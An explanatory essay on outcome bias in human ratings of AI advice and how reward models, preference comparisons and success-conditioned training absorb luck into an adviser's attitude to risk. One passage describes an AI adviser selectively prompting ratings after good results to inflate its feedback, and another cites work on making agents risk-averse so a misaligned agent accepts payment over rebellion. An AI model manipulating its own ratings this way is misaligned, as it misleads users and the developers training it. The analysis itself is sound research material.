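Out of 1,000 such users, 500 have a competent adviser, and 350 of them win. The other 500 have an incompetent one, and 275 of them win. So 350 of the 625 winners, or 56%, had a competent adviser. Among the 375 losers the figure is 150, or 40%. A user who began with even odds should therefore move to 56% after a success and to 40% after a failure. This is an instance of Bayes' rule, which says how much a piece of evidence should change a belief:

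odds after the result = odds before × (chance of this result with a competent adviser ÷ chance of it with an incompetent one)

A success multiplies the odds by 0.70 ÷ 0.55, or 1.27, and a failure multiplies them by 0.30 ÷ 0.45, or 0.67. A failure changes the user's estimate more because failures are rarer in this example. So it isn't always a mistake for a rater to react more strongly to bad results than to good ones.

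Many results together can be strong evidence, even though a single result is weak. If the same adviser's advice succeeds seven times out of ten, the user who started at 50% should be 62% confident that the adviser is competent. If it succeeds 70 times out of 100, the figure rises above 99%. This assumes that the results are independent, so that one piece of bad luck does not affect several of them at once.

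The user has no reason to update on the result if they know everything the adviser knew. For example, if the user can see that the adviser recommended the good gamble and what its chance of success was, the result adds no information about the adviser. The gamble succeeds 70% of the time whoever recommends it, so a success multiplies the odds by 0.70 ÷ 0.70, which is 1, and a failure by 0.30 ÷ 0.30, which is also 1. The user may still have learned a lot about the adviser from the recommendation.

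A result can also teach people about the world. Fischhoff imagines a judge who knows of four struggles just like the one in Nepal, of which the Gurkas won two. If the Gurkas then win another, the judge can properly raise the estimated chance that they will win the next one. By a simple count, it goes from two in four to three in five. The new estimate is a reason to decide differently next time, but not to mark down the earlier decision, because nobody could have used the fifth result before it happened.

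Hershey and Baron returned to the question of fair evidence in *Judgment by outcomes* (1992), a few years after their experiments. According to Lipshitz's 1995 reply, also titled *Judgment by Outcomes*, they criticized research on the subject for failing to establish that judging by outcomes is a bias. That fits their 1988 warning about facts that only the decision-maker knew.

Lipshitz answered that this criticism rested on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent. An ordinary example of that fallacy is reasoning that because rain makes the grass wet and the grass is wet, it has rained. The corresponding mistake here would be to argue that because bad decisions usually end badly and this one ended badly, it was probably a bad decision. Good decisions might end badly just as often. The calculation above avoids this mistake by comparing how often both kinds of adviser fail, and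 it supports only a modest change of belief. Lipshitz also argued that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without settling whether doing so is a bias. They can, but anyone who wants to use the judgments as labels has to settle it.

### Judging people whose effort is visible

In *Understanding Outcome Bias*, Brownback and Kuhn (2019) tried to separate inference from bias by making effort completely visible. They paired students in a game played for real money. One player, the principal, won $6 if a die roll matched one of their winning numbers. The principal started with one winning number, and the other player, the agent, could buy them up to four more at $0.50 each. The principal saw how many the agent had bought and could then cut the agent's earnings by up to $4, paying $0.25 for each dollar cut.

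The principal has already seen the agent's effort, so the roll adds no information about it. Principals still punished agents less after a win. They also punished agents less for each additional number they bought, so the effect of luck can be expressed in terms of effort.

Brownback and Kuhn ran the same test on outsiders recruited online, who had no stake in the roll but could pay to punish the agent. They showed another group of outsiders one round and offered them money for correctly guessing how many numbers the agent bought on average over all 13 rounds.

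| Who judged | What they decided | Effect of a win | Effect of each number bought | Numbers that a win was worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 principals | Punishment | −$0.67 | −$0.36 | 1.9 |
| 99 outsiders | Punishment | −$0.28 | −$0.20 | 1.4 |
| 100 outsiders | Guess of the agent's average | +0.16 | +0.46 | 0.3 |

The last column divides the effect of a win by the effect of the agent buying one more number. A principal who won treated the agent about as leniently as if the agent had bought almost two more numbers.

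Disappointment cannot explain the whole effect, because the outsiders had nothing to be disappointed about. Envy of a richer player is also unlikely, since the outsiders were always the poorest of the three. Brownback and Kuhn instead emphasise the outsiders' guesses that an agent who had been lucky in one round generally put in more effort than an unlucky agent who had bought just as many numbers. This is the closest test so far of the idea that people treat luck as part of someone's character. It also shows people updating their beliefs about an agent from a result when the correct Bayesian update is zero.

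But these mistaken beliefs seem too small to be the main cause. A win changed outsiders' guesses as much as a change of a third of a number would, but it changed their punishments as much as a change of 1.4 numbers would. If people punished agents only for what they believed about them, the two figures should be about the same. By this comparison, beliefs about the agent's usual effort account for at most a quarter of the effect on punishment. The comparison is rough because different people did the guessing and the punishing.

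Brownback and Kuhn also discuss an explanation from Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini (2013). In ordinary life, people seldom see how hard someone tried, and results usually depend partly on effort. People may respond to an unfamiliar game as if the same were true there. This is close to Baron and Hershey's overused rule, and it could explain both the punishments and the guesses.

The bias seems to have made punishment follow effort less closely. Each number an agent bought reduced the punishment by $0.57 when principals decided before learning the roll, but by only $0.36 when they knew the roll first, though this difference falls short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.08). The effects of punishment on later behaviour are clearer. After a punishment of $1, agents who had bought fewer than four numbers bought about 0.12 more in the next round. Agents who had already bought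 all four bought about 0.2 fewer, so punishing bad luck can discourage people who are doing everything they can.

Brownback and Kuhn also let some principals choose whether to see the roll before deciding on a punishment. Nearly 90% looked when it was free, and 30% looked when it cost them $0.25. Principals could have kept luck from affecting their judgment by not looking, but few did so when looking was free.

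### Moral luck

Punishment differs from a rating of decision quality because a principal might think that a bad result deserves more punishment even if the agent did nothing differently. Legal penalties often depend on results in this way. Brownback and Kuhn note that Oregon sets a minimum sentence of 10 years for attempted aggravated murder and 25 years for murder, although an attempt may fail only because the attacker missed.

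Philosophers call the underlying problem moral luck, after two papers with that title that Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel published in 1976. Nagel considers a drunk driver whose car swerves onto the pavement. If nobody is there, he is guilty of reckless driving. If he kills a pedestrian, we blame him far more, even though he had no control over whether anyone was there. Nagel thought that we cannot easily give up either blaming people for results or the principle that people are to blame only for what they control, and he left the conflict unresolved.

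Williams goes further and argues that a result can affect whether a choice was justified. His example is a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who leaves his family to pursue his art. Williams thinks that only success could justify this choice, and the painter can't know beforehand whether he will succeed. But Williams doesn't count every kind of luck. Failing for lack of talent would show that the painter was wrong to go, but failing because an injury on the journey stopped him from painting would not. A losing spin of a roulette wheel is like the injury, so even Williams's argument gives little support to marking down a gamble because it lost.

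Norvin Richards, in *Luck and Desert* (1986), argues that luck changes only our evidence about what people deserve. We rarely know how recklessly a driver behaved, and a death is some evidence of it. This is the Bayesian argument applied to blame, and it implies that two drivers deserve equal blame if we know that they behaved identically. Nagel's supporters can reply that we still feel a difference between the drivers even when we know this. The principals in Brownback and Kuhn's game saw the agent's effort and still punished bad luck. Their behaviour counts against Richards's argument as an account of how people blame, but it does not show that they were right to punish bad luck.

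Baron and Hershey give a practical defence of punishing by results. Courts usually have trouble finding out what someone knew, so the severity of the harm is a clue to the degree of negligence. Even when a court does know, keeping to the general rule of punishing by results may set a clearer precedent. These reasons apply to running a system of penalties, and they don't give someone who knows all the facts a reason to rate a decision lower because it turned out badly. A person could therefore accept Nagel's view of blame and still think that a label for good advice should ignore luck.

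### Advisers whose reasoning the user cannot see

People who ask an AI adviser for help usually know less about the decision than Baron and Hershey's students did. The adviser may have compared options that it does not mention, or relied on facts that the user cannot check. Baron and Hershey would say there is a lot of actor information here, and they think results are most useful in such cases, especially when decision-makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew.

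The fair adjustment is still small. In the example with two kinds of adviser, the unseen gamble is worth £625 on average before the result, halfway between £700 and £550. After a success, the user should think it 56% likely that the advice was the good gamble, which gives an expected value of £634. After a failure, the expected value is £610. These two estimates differ by only £24, although the payouts differ by £1,000.

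If the rating scale ran from the poor gamble to the good one, however, £24 would be 16% of it. That is close to the 17% gap in Baron and Hershey's money gambles, where students could see the odds and had nothing to infer. The same gap can therefore come from reasonable inference or pure error, depending on the rater, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone.

An adviser can also distort its ratings by influencing which results people hear about. In another version of Brownback and Kuhn's game, agents saw the roll first and decided whether to show it to the principal before the punishment. They showed 85% of wins but only 46% of losses, and 64% were willing to pay to show a win. Principals punished agents about $0.44 less when they saw a win than when the win stayed hidden. Brownback and Kuhn compare this with a financial adviser who reports on a portfolio only when the market is up.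 An AI adviser could get a similar advantage by asking for ratings, or reminding users of its earlier advice, mainly when things had gone well.

If users could see the adviser's reasoning, they would need to infer less from results. If the user saw both gambles and their odds, the fair gap would fall from £24 to zero. But this works only if the explanation includes what actually determined the recommendation and the user can tell good reasoning from bad. Baron and Hershey's students had every relevant fact about the X-ray and still preferred the wrong decision. A user who can't follow the explanation, or has good reason to distrust it, is right to keep giving results some weight.

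## What an adviser learns from ratings that depend on results

An adviser learns from many ratings, so the average rating of each piece of advice across good and bad luck is what matters. Outcome bias can leave those averages unchanged, raise them for gambles, or raise them for safe advice. The effect depends mainly on how the rating changes from one result to another, and the overall size of the bias can matter less.

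### A bias that averages out

Suppose a rater knows the three offers in the earlier example: the good gamble (a 70% chance of £1,000), the safe option (£600 for certain) and the poor gamble (a 55% chance of £1,000). The rater scores advice in pounds by this rule:

rating = quality + b × (result − expected result)

Quality is the expected payment, the term in brackets is luck, and b is how strongly luck affects the rating. A rater with b = 0 ignores the result. Because quality equals the expected result here, a rater with b = 1 reports only what the person received.

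Now average over many people who received the same advice. Quality is the same for all of them, and their average result is the expected result, so the bias disappears:

average rating = quality + b × (expected result − expected result) = quality

With b = 0.2, for example, the good gamble is rated £760 when it pays off and £560 when it does not. Each rating is wrong, but the average rating, 0.7 × 760 + 0.3 × 560 = 700, is correct.

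A reward model can learn this average for each alternative if raters give numerical scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that it does so if it minimises the squared error of its predictions. A policy can also learn from the ratings directly. The standard method, set out in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), changes the probability of an answer in proportion to its score minus a baseline. A lucky result raises the probability too much and an unlucky one lowers it too much, but these errors cancel over many answers.

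An adviser needs more ratings when they depend on results. Payments from the good gamble have a standard deviation of £1,000 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about £458, so luck adds noise with a standard deviation of £458 × b to each rating. The good gamble is worth only £100 more than the safe option. If b = 1, the adviser needs about 84 ratings to reduce the standard error of their average to £50, half of that difference. If b = 0.2, it needs about four.

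A developer needs few extra ratings to make up for the noise from outcome bias if raters already disagree for other reasons. For a gamble that wins 70% of the time, the 9.9-point gap in Baron and Hershey's money gambles would add about 21 to the variance (the square of the standard deviation). Disagreement among students who saw the same result contributed between 100 and 484. The developer would therefore need roughly 4% to 21% more ratings for the same precision.

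The errors cancel only if the rater has the right expectation. Someone who hears "this could pay £1,000" may treat £1,000 as the expected result. The good gamble's average rating then falls to 700 − 300b, which is below the safe option's £600 if b is more than a third.

Good and bad results must also be equally likely to reach the rater. If users reported 85% of wins but only 46% of losses, as agents did in Brownback and Kuhn's game, the poor gamble would seem to pay £693 on average. It would then look better than the safe option, even to a rater whose scores were exactly proportional to money.

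### Thresholds and losses

*Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025) criticises popular training methods for considering only the average reward, which makes them neutral about risk. But they are neutral about risk in the rater's scores, and those scores may not rise evenly with money. The table shows the average score of each option under four rules:

| How the rater scores a result | Good gamble | Safe option | Poor gamble | Order learned |
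|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the money | 700 | 600 | 550 | Good, safe, poor (correct) |
| Thumbs-up for £800 or more | 0.70 | 0 | 0.55 | Good, poor, safe |
| Thumbs-up for £500 or more | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.55 | Safe, good, poor |
| Difference from £600, with shortfalls counted double | −80 | 0 | −320 | Safe, good, poor |

Under a thumbs-up rule, an option's average score is its chance of reaching the threshold. If the threshold is £800, the safe option never reaches it, so even a 1% chance of £1,000 scores higher. If the threshold is £500, the safe option always reaches it, so nothing can score higher, not even a 99% chance of a million pounds. Lowering the threshold by £300 therefore turns an adviser that gambles too much into one that gambles too little.

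The £800 rule does less harm in this example. If all three offers are available, the adviser still recommends the good gamble, and it makes a mistake only when the person must choose between the safe option and the poor gamble. The £500 rule leads to the wrong recommendation whenever the safe option and the good gamble are both available. A developer who trains only on answers that led to success also applies a threshold.

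Real users have different standards, which can help the ratings rank the options correctly. If some users give a thumbs-up for £500 or more and the rest for £800 or more, the safe option's score is the share of users with the lower standard, and the ranking is correct if that share is between 55% and 70%. If users' standards are spread evenly from nothing to £1,000, the scores are 0.70, 0.60 and 0.55, exactly in proportion to the expected payments. An adviser can therefore learn the right lesson from thumbs ratings, but a developer can't rely on this without knowing what users were hoping for.

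The last rule in the table compares each payment with the £600 the person could have had for certain, and counts shortfalls twice as much as gains. The good gamble gains £400 in 70% of cases and falls £600 short in the other 30%, so its score is 0.7 × 400 − 2 × 0.3 × 600 = −80. The safe option scores higher than the good gamble once shortfalls count more than about 1.56 times as much as gains. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, use a weight of 2.25 to represent loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains. At that weight the good gamble scores −125.

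This rule also depends on what the rater compares the result with. A rater who has forgotten the £600 and compares each result with zero sees no losses and ranks the options correctly. Baron and Hershey's students took some account of the option not chosen.

Researchers sometimes deliberately give bad results more weight. One measure of risk, conditional value at risk, averages only the worst results, up to a chosen share of the total. The worst 70% of the good gamble's results average £571, so a developer who trained an adviser to maximise that average would get one that prefers the safe option. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a policy that lets the user choose this share without retraining the model.

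Averaging only the best results has the opposite effect. The best 90% of the poor gamble's results average £611, which puts it above the safe option. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) reports an experiment of this kind in a small grid world, where riskier paths offered a higher best result but a lower average. The learner took as much risk as possible when its objective counted at most the best tenth of results, and took less risk as that share increased.

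### Comparing two results

Raters usually choose between two answers instead of scoring each one. If they see a result for each answer and prefer the one that paid more, they choose the poor gamble over the safe option in 55% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the standard formula for reward models given earlier, this gives the poor gamble a score 0.2 points higher, so the adviser learns to recommend it over an option worth £50 more.

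This happens because a comparison does not record the size of the difference. The poor gamble wins by £400 and loses by £600, but each result counts as one comparison. If its prize were £1,200, it would be worth £660 on average and would be the right advice, yet it would still win 55% of the time. A model trained only on these comparisons cannot distinguish the two cases, however many comparisons it is given. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that when something hidden affects the labels, no method that learns only from comparisons can always recover the order of the expected values.

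Bias that averages out in scores can still do harm in comparisons. With b = 0.2, a rater values the poor gamble at £640 when it pays and £440 when it does not. The safe option is worth £600, so a perfectly consistent rater prefers the poor gamble whenever it pays, which is 55% of the time. A rater who looks only at the money would do the same, and so would a consistent rater with any b above one ninth.

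Inconsistent raters can give better labels here. Suppose b is still 0.2, but each comparison also includes a random error with a standard deviation of £20. The poor gamble then wins 54% of comparisons. If the standard deviation is £200, it wins only 41%, and the adviser learns the correct order. Large errors often reverse close comparisons but rarely clear ones, so the share of wins starts to reflect the size of the difference. A developer who trained raters to be more consistent without reducing their outcome bias could make the adviser worse.

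Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, object to the common assumption that people compare behaviour by the total reward it earned. They point out that this can favour a bad choice with a lucky result, such as buying a lottery ticket that wins. They propose that people instead compare regret, or how far each choice's expected value falls below that of the best available choice. With all three offers available, the regret is zero for the good gamble, £100 for the safe option and £150 for the poor gamble, whatever each one turns out to pay.

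Knox and colleagues' regret model predicted people's preferences better than the usual model. But they collected those preferences in a task without chance events, so the result does not show that people ignore luck. They suspect that people can judge either the decision or its result, depending on how researchers train them and ask the question. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes a further problem for raters who judge the decision. If they wrongly assume that a car will drive perfectly, they may prefer a short route beside a cliff to a longer, safer one. Similarly, a rater might approve an ambitious plan because they overestimate how well the person will carry it out.

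### Luck as a hidden vote

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe what a Bradley-Terry reward model learns when labels depend on hidden context, which is information that affects the label but is not given to the model. In their example, a chatbot helps students apply to college. Most users have high incomes and prefer answers that leave out a grant for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. This helps the majority slightly and harms the students who need the grant.

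Luck fits the same definition when the rater sees the result but the reward model sees only the request and the advice. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the model then ranks the alternatives by their Borda count, the average probability that raters prefer an alternative to the others. They assume unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a model flexible enough to give each alternative any score.

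The Borda count is also a voting rule. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below. In the example, each combination of good and bad luck plays the part of a group of voters, whose size is the chance of that combination. Ties earn half a point, and the two gambles pay independently of each other:

| What happens | Chance | Points for good gamble | Points for safe option | Points for poor gamble |
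|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both gambles pay | 38.5% | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Only the good gamble pays | 31.5% | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the poor gamble pays | 16.5% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Neither pays | 13.5% | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 1.275 | 0.75 | 0.975 |

The good gamble has, on average, a 64% chance of being preferred to a rival, compared with 49% for the poor gamble and 38% for the safe option. The reward model learns to rank the three in that order.

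The main step of the proof uses the fact that, at the best-fitting scores, each option's predicted wins against all its rivals add up to its actual total. This ignores a small correction that keeps the scores from growing too large. Suppose the poor gamble had more total wins than the safe option, but its score was no higher. The model would then predict no more wins for the gamble than for the safe option, which contradicts the actual totals. The option with more wins must therefore have the higher score.

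An option's total depends on which other options raters compare it with, so adding more options can reverse the order of two existing ones. Suppose the adviser sometimes recommends two further offers, one of £500 for certain and one of £400 for certain. The safe option beats both every time, while the good gamble beats each of them only 70% of the time. The safe option's average chance of being preferred rises to 69%, above the good gamble's 67%. The adviser therefore learns to prefer the safe option, although the good gamble still wins 70% of their direct comparisons and its expected value is £100 higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this kind of reversal can occur even if most raters prefer the option with the higher expected value in every pair.

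Comparisons therefore favour whatever is most likely to come out ahead of the other answers in the data, which is not always a gamble. Siththaranjan and colleagues ran a simulation in which gambles lost badly. They gave each alternative an average value between 0 and 1. Those below 0.8 always paid their value, while the rest paid either double their value or nothing, depending on a single coin toss they all shared. Ordinary preference learning produced scores close to the Borda count, which ranks the best alternative, worth 1 on average, level with one that always pays 0.45.

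The order is right if luck has the same distribution for every alternative and a few technical conditions hold. The distributions might be roughly the same for two similar jobs, but they differ between a gamble and a certain payment, which is the kind of choice where an adviser most needs to weigh risk correctly.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that estimates a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one number. In their simulation, it correctly identified the alternatives whose value depended on the coin. A developer could use such a model to detect that luck had affected the ratings of some advice. But they suggest using the range to prefer answers whose low-end scores are still good, which would penalise the good gamble for its 30% chance of paying nothing.

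*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) instead trains several policies, so that each group of people can have one that suits it. This could help with differences in users' incomes but not with luck, because nobody knows when the advice is given whether the user will be lucky.

### Which rule people follow

Most published experiments on outcome bias cannot show which of these rules raters follow, because they use only two results, such as the man living or dying, or the gamble winning or losing. A straight line, a threshold and a curve with extra weight on losses can each fit any two data points. The gap of 9.9 points in the money gambles could therefore come from a bias that averages out or from one that reverses the order of the options.

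Blank and colleagues' study of the London Olympics does not settle this either, because a correlation does not show whether the rating rises steadily with success or jumps once the result is good enough.

In one of Baron and Hershey's choices, students rated decisions between an 80% chance of $300 and a certain $200. If we weight their ratings by the gamble's chances of winning and losing, the average is 4.7 for taking the gamble and 10.5 for taking the certain $200. An adviser trained on these ratings would recommend the certain $200, although the gamble pays $240 on average.

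This does not show that outcome bias caused the preference for the $200. Many people would take the certain money anyway, and the experiment has no ratings from students who did not know how the gamble came out. If those ratings also averaged 4.7 and 10.5, the bias would have averaged out and ordinary caution would explain the preference. Researchers could settle this by asking some people to rate a choice without knowing its result, and others to rate the same choice after learning one of several results, such as payments of £0, £300, £600 and £1,000.

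### Do models copy the attitude in their labels?

The calculations assume that a model learns whatever attitude to risk the labels reflect. Wang and colleagues tested this with six small open models. They generated pairs of lotteries with stated odds and used a formula to choose between them, so the labels reflected a known attitude, such as mild caution, a taste for risk or loss aversion. They trained the models on these choices, sometimes by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that needs no reward model.

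After DPO, the models matched between 85% and 98% of the formula's choices on new lotteries. A perfect copy of the formula would have matched 94% to almost 100%, because the labels included some randomness. The models learned to seek risk as easily as they learned caution. Putting up to 40 examples in the prompt instead of training the models did not work.

The attitude spread unevenly to other subjects. On a questionnaire about everyday risks, models trained to have different attitudes differed most in their answers about money, and less in their answers about health, ethics, recreation and social life. Training an adviser on labels from financial advice might therefore do little to change how it discusses surgery.

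Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, found that the form of the question matters as well. They wanted AI agents to be cautious about their own resources, so that an agent with bad aims would accept a payment for cooperating instead of gambling on rebellion. They defined this caution as constant absolute risk aversion, under which the value of a gamble does not depend on how much the agent already has. At their setting, a 50% chance of $100 is worth about $38 for certain.

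Dhoot and colleagues trained some models directly on multiple-choice questions about gambles, and others on a written description of a cautious character, applied to open-ended situations. When the researchers removed the list of options and let the models divide the money freely, the models trained on multiple-choice questions often put the whole budget into the gamble. A model can learn to choose cautiously in one format without becoming cautious in general. When the format changed, character training worked better than multiple-choice training for only two of the four models.

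Caution that suits an agent's choices about its own resources would make for poor advice. At the same setting, with pounds in place of dollars, the good gamble is worth only about as much as a guaranteed £120. In the models where character training worked best, the caution carried over to choices about a user's money, though it was weaker there than in choices about the agent's own.

Models also have attitudes to risk before anyone trains them on hindsight labels. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments with different average returns and risks. All twelve were risk-averse, to different degrees. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) reports a strong taste for risk in the two models it covers, Llama and OLMo. The studies used different models and tasks, so they do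 not directly contradict each other, but they make it unsafe to assume that a new adviser starts out neutral.

Training that has nothing to do with results can also change a model's attitude to risk. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, trained Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, to be harmless, helpful and honest. The original model mostly described itself as neutral about risk, but the trained one gave a risk-averse answer 98% of the time. The trained model also invested less, and instructions to seek risk did not easily reverse the change. Wang and colleagues found much smaller differences on a standard questionnaire about financial risk. The versions of Llama and Qwen trained by their developers to follow instructions were slightly more cautious than the original versions, but all scored in the average range for people.

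None of these experiments trained a model on ratings from people who knew the results. To find out whether such ratings have made an adviser cautious, a developer would need to compare it with a second copy of the same model, trained on ratings of the same advice from people who had not seen the results. Without that comparison, the developer could mistake an effect of ordinary safety training for an effect of outcome bias.

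## Training on successes only and the pull towards gambles

A developer can also train an adviser using success conditioning, which means teaching it to imitate only past advice that preceded a good result. Some of those results were lucky, so the method can lead the adviser to gamble, but mainly when the developer's definition of success ignores how much people won or lost.

### How success conditioning works

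The model answers many requests. A person or a program marks each answer as a success or a failure, and the developer discards the failures. The developer then trains the model to predict the words of the remaining answers, just as it first learned from examples. The developer can repeat the cycle with the new model.

Russo (2026) notes in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that this procedure has many names. Language-model developers call it rejection sampling followed by fine-tuning, and have used it on Meta's Llama models and DeepSeek-R1. In STaR, a model trains on its own reasoning when that reasoning led to a correct answer. Some robots learn from the practice runs that an automatic detector counted as successful.

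Return-conditioned models, such as Decision Transformer (2021), have a similar effect without discarding any runs. The developer labels every past run with the total reward it earned, called its return, and the model learns to predict each action from the situation and the return. The developer then asks for a high return, and the model takes the actions that usually went with high returns in the past runs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that RLHF and DPO can be read as large-scale versions of this idea, with a learned preference in place of the return.

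If the model imitates the successes perfectly, one round changes the probability of each option by a simple rule:

new probability = old probability × (option's success rate ÷ average success rate)

This is Bayes' rule again. The new probability is the chance that the adviser had recommended this option, given that the advice succeeded.

Under the rule, discarded failures still have an effect, because an option that fails more often leaves fewer examples to train on. If an adviser recommends two options 100 times each, and one succeeds 70 times and the other 55 times, the model trains on 70 examples of the first and 55 of the second. But these examples don't show how bad the failures were, or whether a success was narrow or large.

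### A gamble that more data does not cure

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed how this can go wrong in a small task where an agent chooses once among three actions. One action always earns a reward of 1, and the other two are gambles that lose on average. The training data are 100,000 choices made at random, so each action appears about equally often.

Suppose the developer asks a return-conditioned model for a reward of 1. In the data, every agent that took the certain reward got exactly 1. One of the gambles also pays 1 about half the time, and loses enough otherwise to average −2.5. Among the runs that earned 1, two-thirds therefore took the certain reward and one-third gambled. The model copies those proportions, and its average reward is

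2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

More data would only make the model's estimates of the two shares more precise. The shares correctly describe what agents did before they earned 1, but the developer wanted to know which action would reliably earn 1. The model's evidence leaves out the runs in which the same gamble lost.

Paster and colleagues compared Decision Transformer with their own method, ESPER, and with Conservative Q-Learning, a value-based method. Value-based methods estimate the average return of each action and select the action with the highest estimate. The best possible score on every task was 1.

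| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-Learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2048, a puzzle in which new tiles appear at random | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The gambling score of −0.02 is consistent with the predicted −0.17, since the standard deviation across the three training runs was 0.24. In the puzzle, Decision Transformer did no better with all 5 million steps of data than with 5% of them.

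They also tested the methods on Connect Four against an opponent that played perfectly, except that it sometimes failed to block the rightmost column. An agent could win reliably by playing well, or quickly by stacking its pieces in that column, which worked only if the opponent failed to block. Half of the training games came from a player that always stacked that column. ESPER scored 0.99 and Conservative Q-Learning 0.61. The result for Decision Transformer is unclear, because the paper reports a score of 0.8 in one place and a maximum possible score of 0.2 in another.

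Earlier tests had mostly failed to reveal the problem because they used simulated robots and Atari games, where chance plays little part. An action sequence that worked once in such a game will work again.

### How ESPER removes luck

ESPER replaces the return a run happened to earn with the average return of similar runs. The difficulty is deciding which runs are similar, because if a group contained only winning gambles, its average would be as misleading as a single lucky result.

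The method therefore trains a network to sort runs into groups. The group label must help a second network predict what the agent did, without helping a third network predict what the environment did next any better than it could from the run's history alone. A label that separated winning gambles from losing ones would help the third network, so training discourages such labels.

In the gambling task, the sorting network can meet both requirements by making one group for each action. ESPER then calculates each group's average return, which is 1 for the certain reward and −2.5 for the gamble described above, and trains a return-conditioned model on these averages. When asked for a return of 1, the model now takes only the certain reward, because every run that gambled is labelled with a lower average.

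For an adviser, the same idea would mean labelling each recommendation of the poor gamble from the earlier example with £550, whether the gamble paid £1,000 or nothing. That requires enough similar cases to average and a model that can roughly predict what happens after the advice. Paster and colleagues warn that ESPER may fail without such a model. ESPER's adversarial training is also sensitive to its settings, and different training runs can produce different groups.

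Soon after the theory behind ESPER appeared, Yang and others found a counterexample to the original proof, which had assumed that the labels only needed to be independent of luck given the latest situation and action. Paster and colleagues revised the theorem to require independence given the whole history and a policy that can remember that history. They reported that the simpler version still worked well in practice.

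Later researchers applied the idea to games with opponents. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that a high return may mean only that the opponent played badly. In 2024, Tang and others dealt with this by training on the worst return an opponent could force, but their calculation is accurate only if the game has no chance events, so luck can still distort the results.

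### When copying successes cannot do harm

Russo proves that success conditioning can't make a policy worse if the success mark matches the true objective and the model imitates the successes exactly, even though the gambling task could suggest otherwise.

For a single choice, the proof takes a few lines. Let q be the success rate of an option, and average over the options as often as the current policy chooses them. After one round, the policy chooses each option in proportion to its old probability times q, so the new success rate is

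average of q² ÷ average of q = average of q + (variance of q ÷ average of q)

A variance is never negative, so the success rate cannot fall. It rises whenever the policy tries options with different success rates. Russo extends the result to tasks with many steps and chance events.

The improvement can be tiny. In Russo's example, a policy chooses equally often between two options, or arms, that succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. The gain is the variance of the success rates, 0.005² = 0.000025, divided by their average, 0.5, which is 0.00005. After one round of training on successes, the policy chooses the better arm 50.5% of the time and succeeds at a rate of 0.50005. Always choosing the better arm would give 0.505, so the round closes 1% of the gap.

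Russo measures the spread in success rates by dividing the variance of q by the square of its average, and calls the result action-influence. In this example it is 0.0001. He proves that it equals both the relative improvement for a single choice and the change in the policy, measured by chi-squared divergence. The method therefore fails by barely changing the policy, which a developer can see by comparing the model before and after training, without collecting new results.

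He also shows that, to a first approximation, success conditioning gives the largest improvement of any policy that stays within that distance of the old one. The chi-squared measure penalises shifts towards rarely tried options. If an adviser recommends an option 1% of the time, it will recommend it only 2% of the time after one round, even if the option's success rate is twice the average.

Repeating the procedure eventually overcomes this caution. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, proved that, under fairly mild conditions, repeated rounds converge to the best policy that uses only options the starting policy already tried. An adviser that starts out never recommending an option will therefore never learn to recommend it this way. Convergence can also be slow. With Russo's two arms, the policy needs 110 rounds to reach the point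 where it chooses the better arm 90% of the time.

In the gambling task, the random policy that produced the data earned less than −0.5 on average, so Decision Transformer's −0.17 was an improvement. If it could collect new data and condition on a reward of 1 again, its odds of choosing the certain reward over the gamble would double each round, starting from 2:1 after the first. Its average reward would rise to 0.3 after the second round and approach 1 with further rounds. It had to stop after one round because it learned from a fixed set of past choices.

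Russo's proof in effect assumes unlimited data and a perfect imitator. A real developer has neither, and Russo leaves most of the effects of limited data and large-scale training for later work. The other condition, that the mark must match the objective, matters most when luck affects outcomes.

### Choosing a mark for success

The results of advice vary by degree, but success conditioning requires each result to be classed as a success or a failure, so developers often choose a threshold and count every result above it as a success.

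Russo describes a way to make the mark match the objective instead. The method rescales the results to run from 0 to 1, then marks each case as a success with a probability equal to its rescaled result, and keeps that mark. In the earlier example, where the largest payment is £1,000, a case that paid £1,000 always counts as a success, one that paid £600 does so with a probability of 60%, and one that paid nothing never does. Each option's success rate is then proportional to its average payment (0.70, 0.60 and 0.55), so a policy that succeeds more often also earns more.

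The random draw adds noise, which a developer could avoid by keeping every case and weighting each one by its payment. Brun and Sun note that this method, called reward-weighted regression, produces the same update.

The table applies the unbiased mark and two thresholds to an adviser that at first recommends the three options equally often. The last column assumes that the developer collects new results after each round.

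| What counts as success | Good gamble | Safe option | Poor gamble | Mean payment after one round | Mean after many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 33% | 33% | £617 | – |
| Unbiased mark | 38% | 32% | 30% | £623 | £700 |
| £800 or more | 56% | 0% | 44% | £634 | £700 |
| £500 or more | 31% | 44% | 24% | £619 | £600 |

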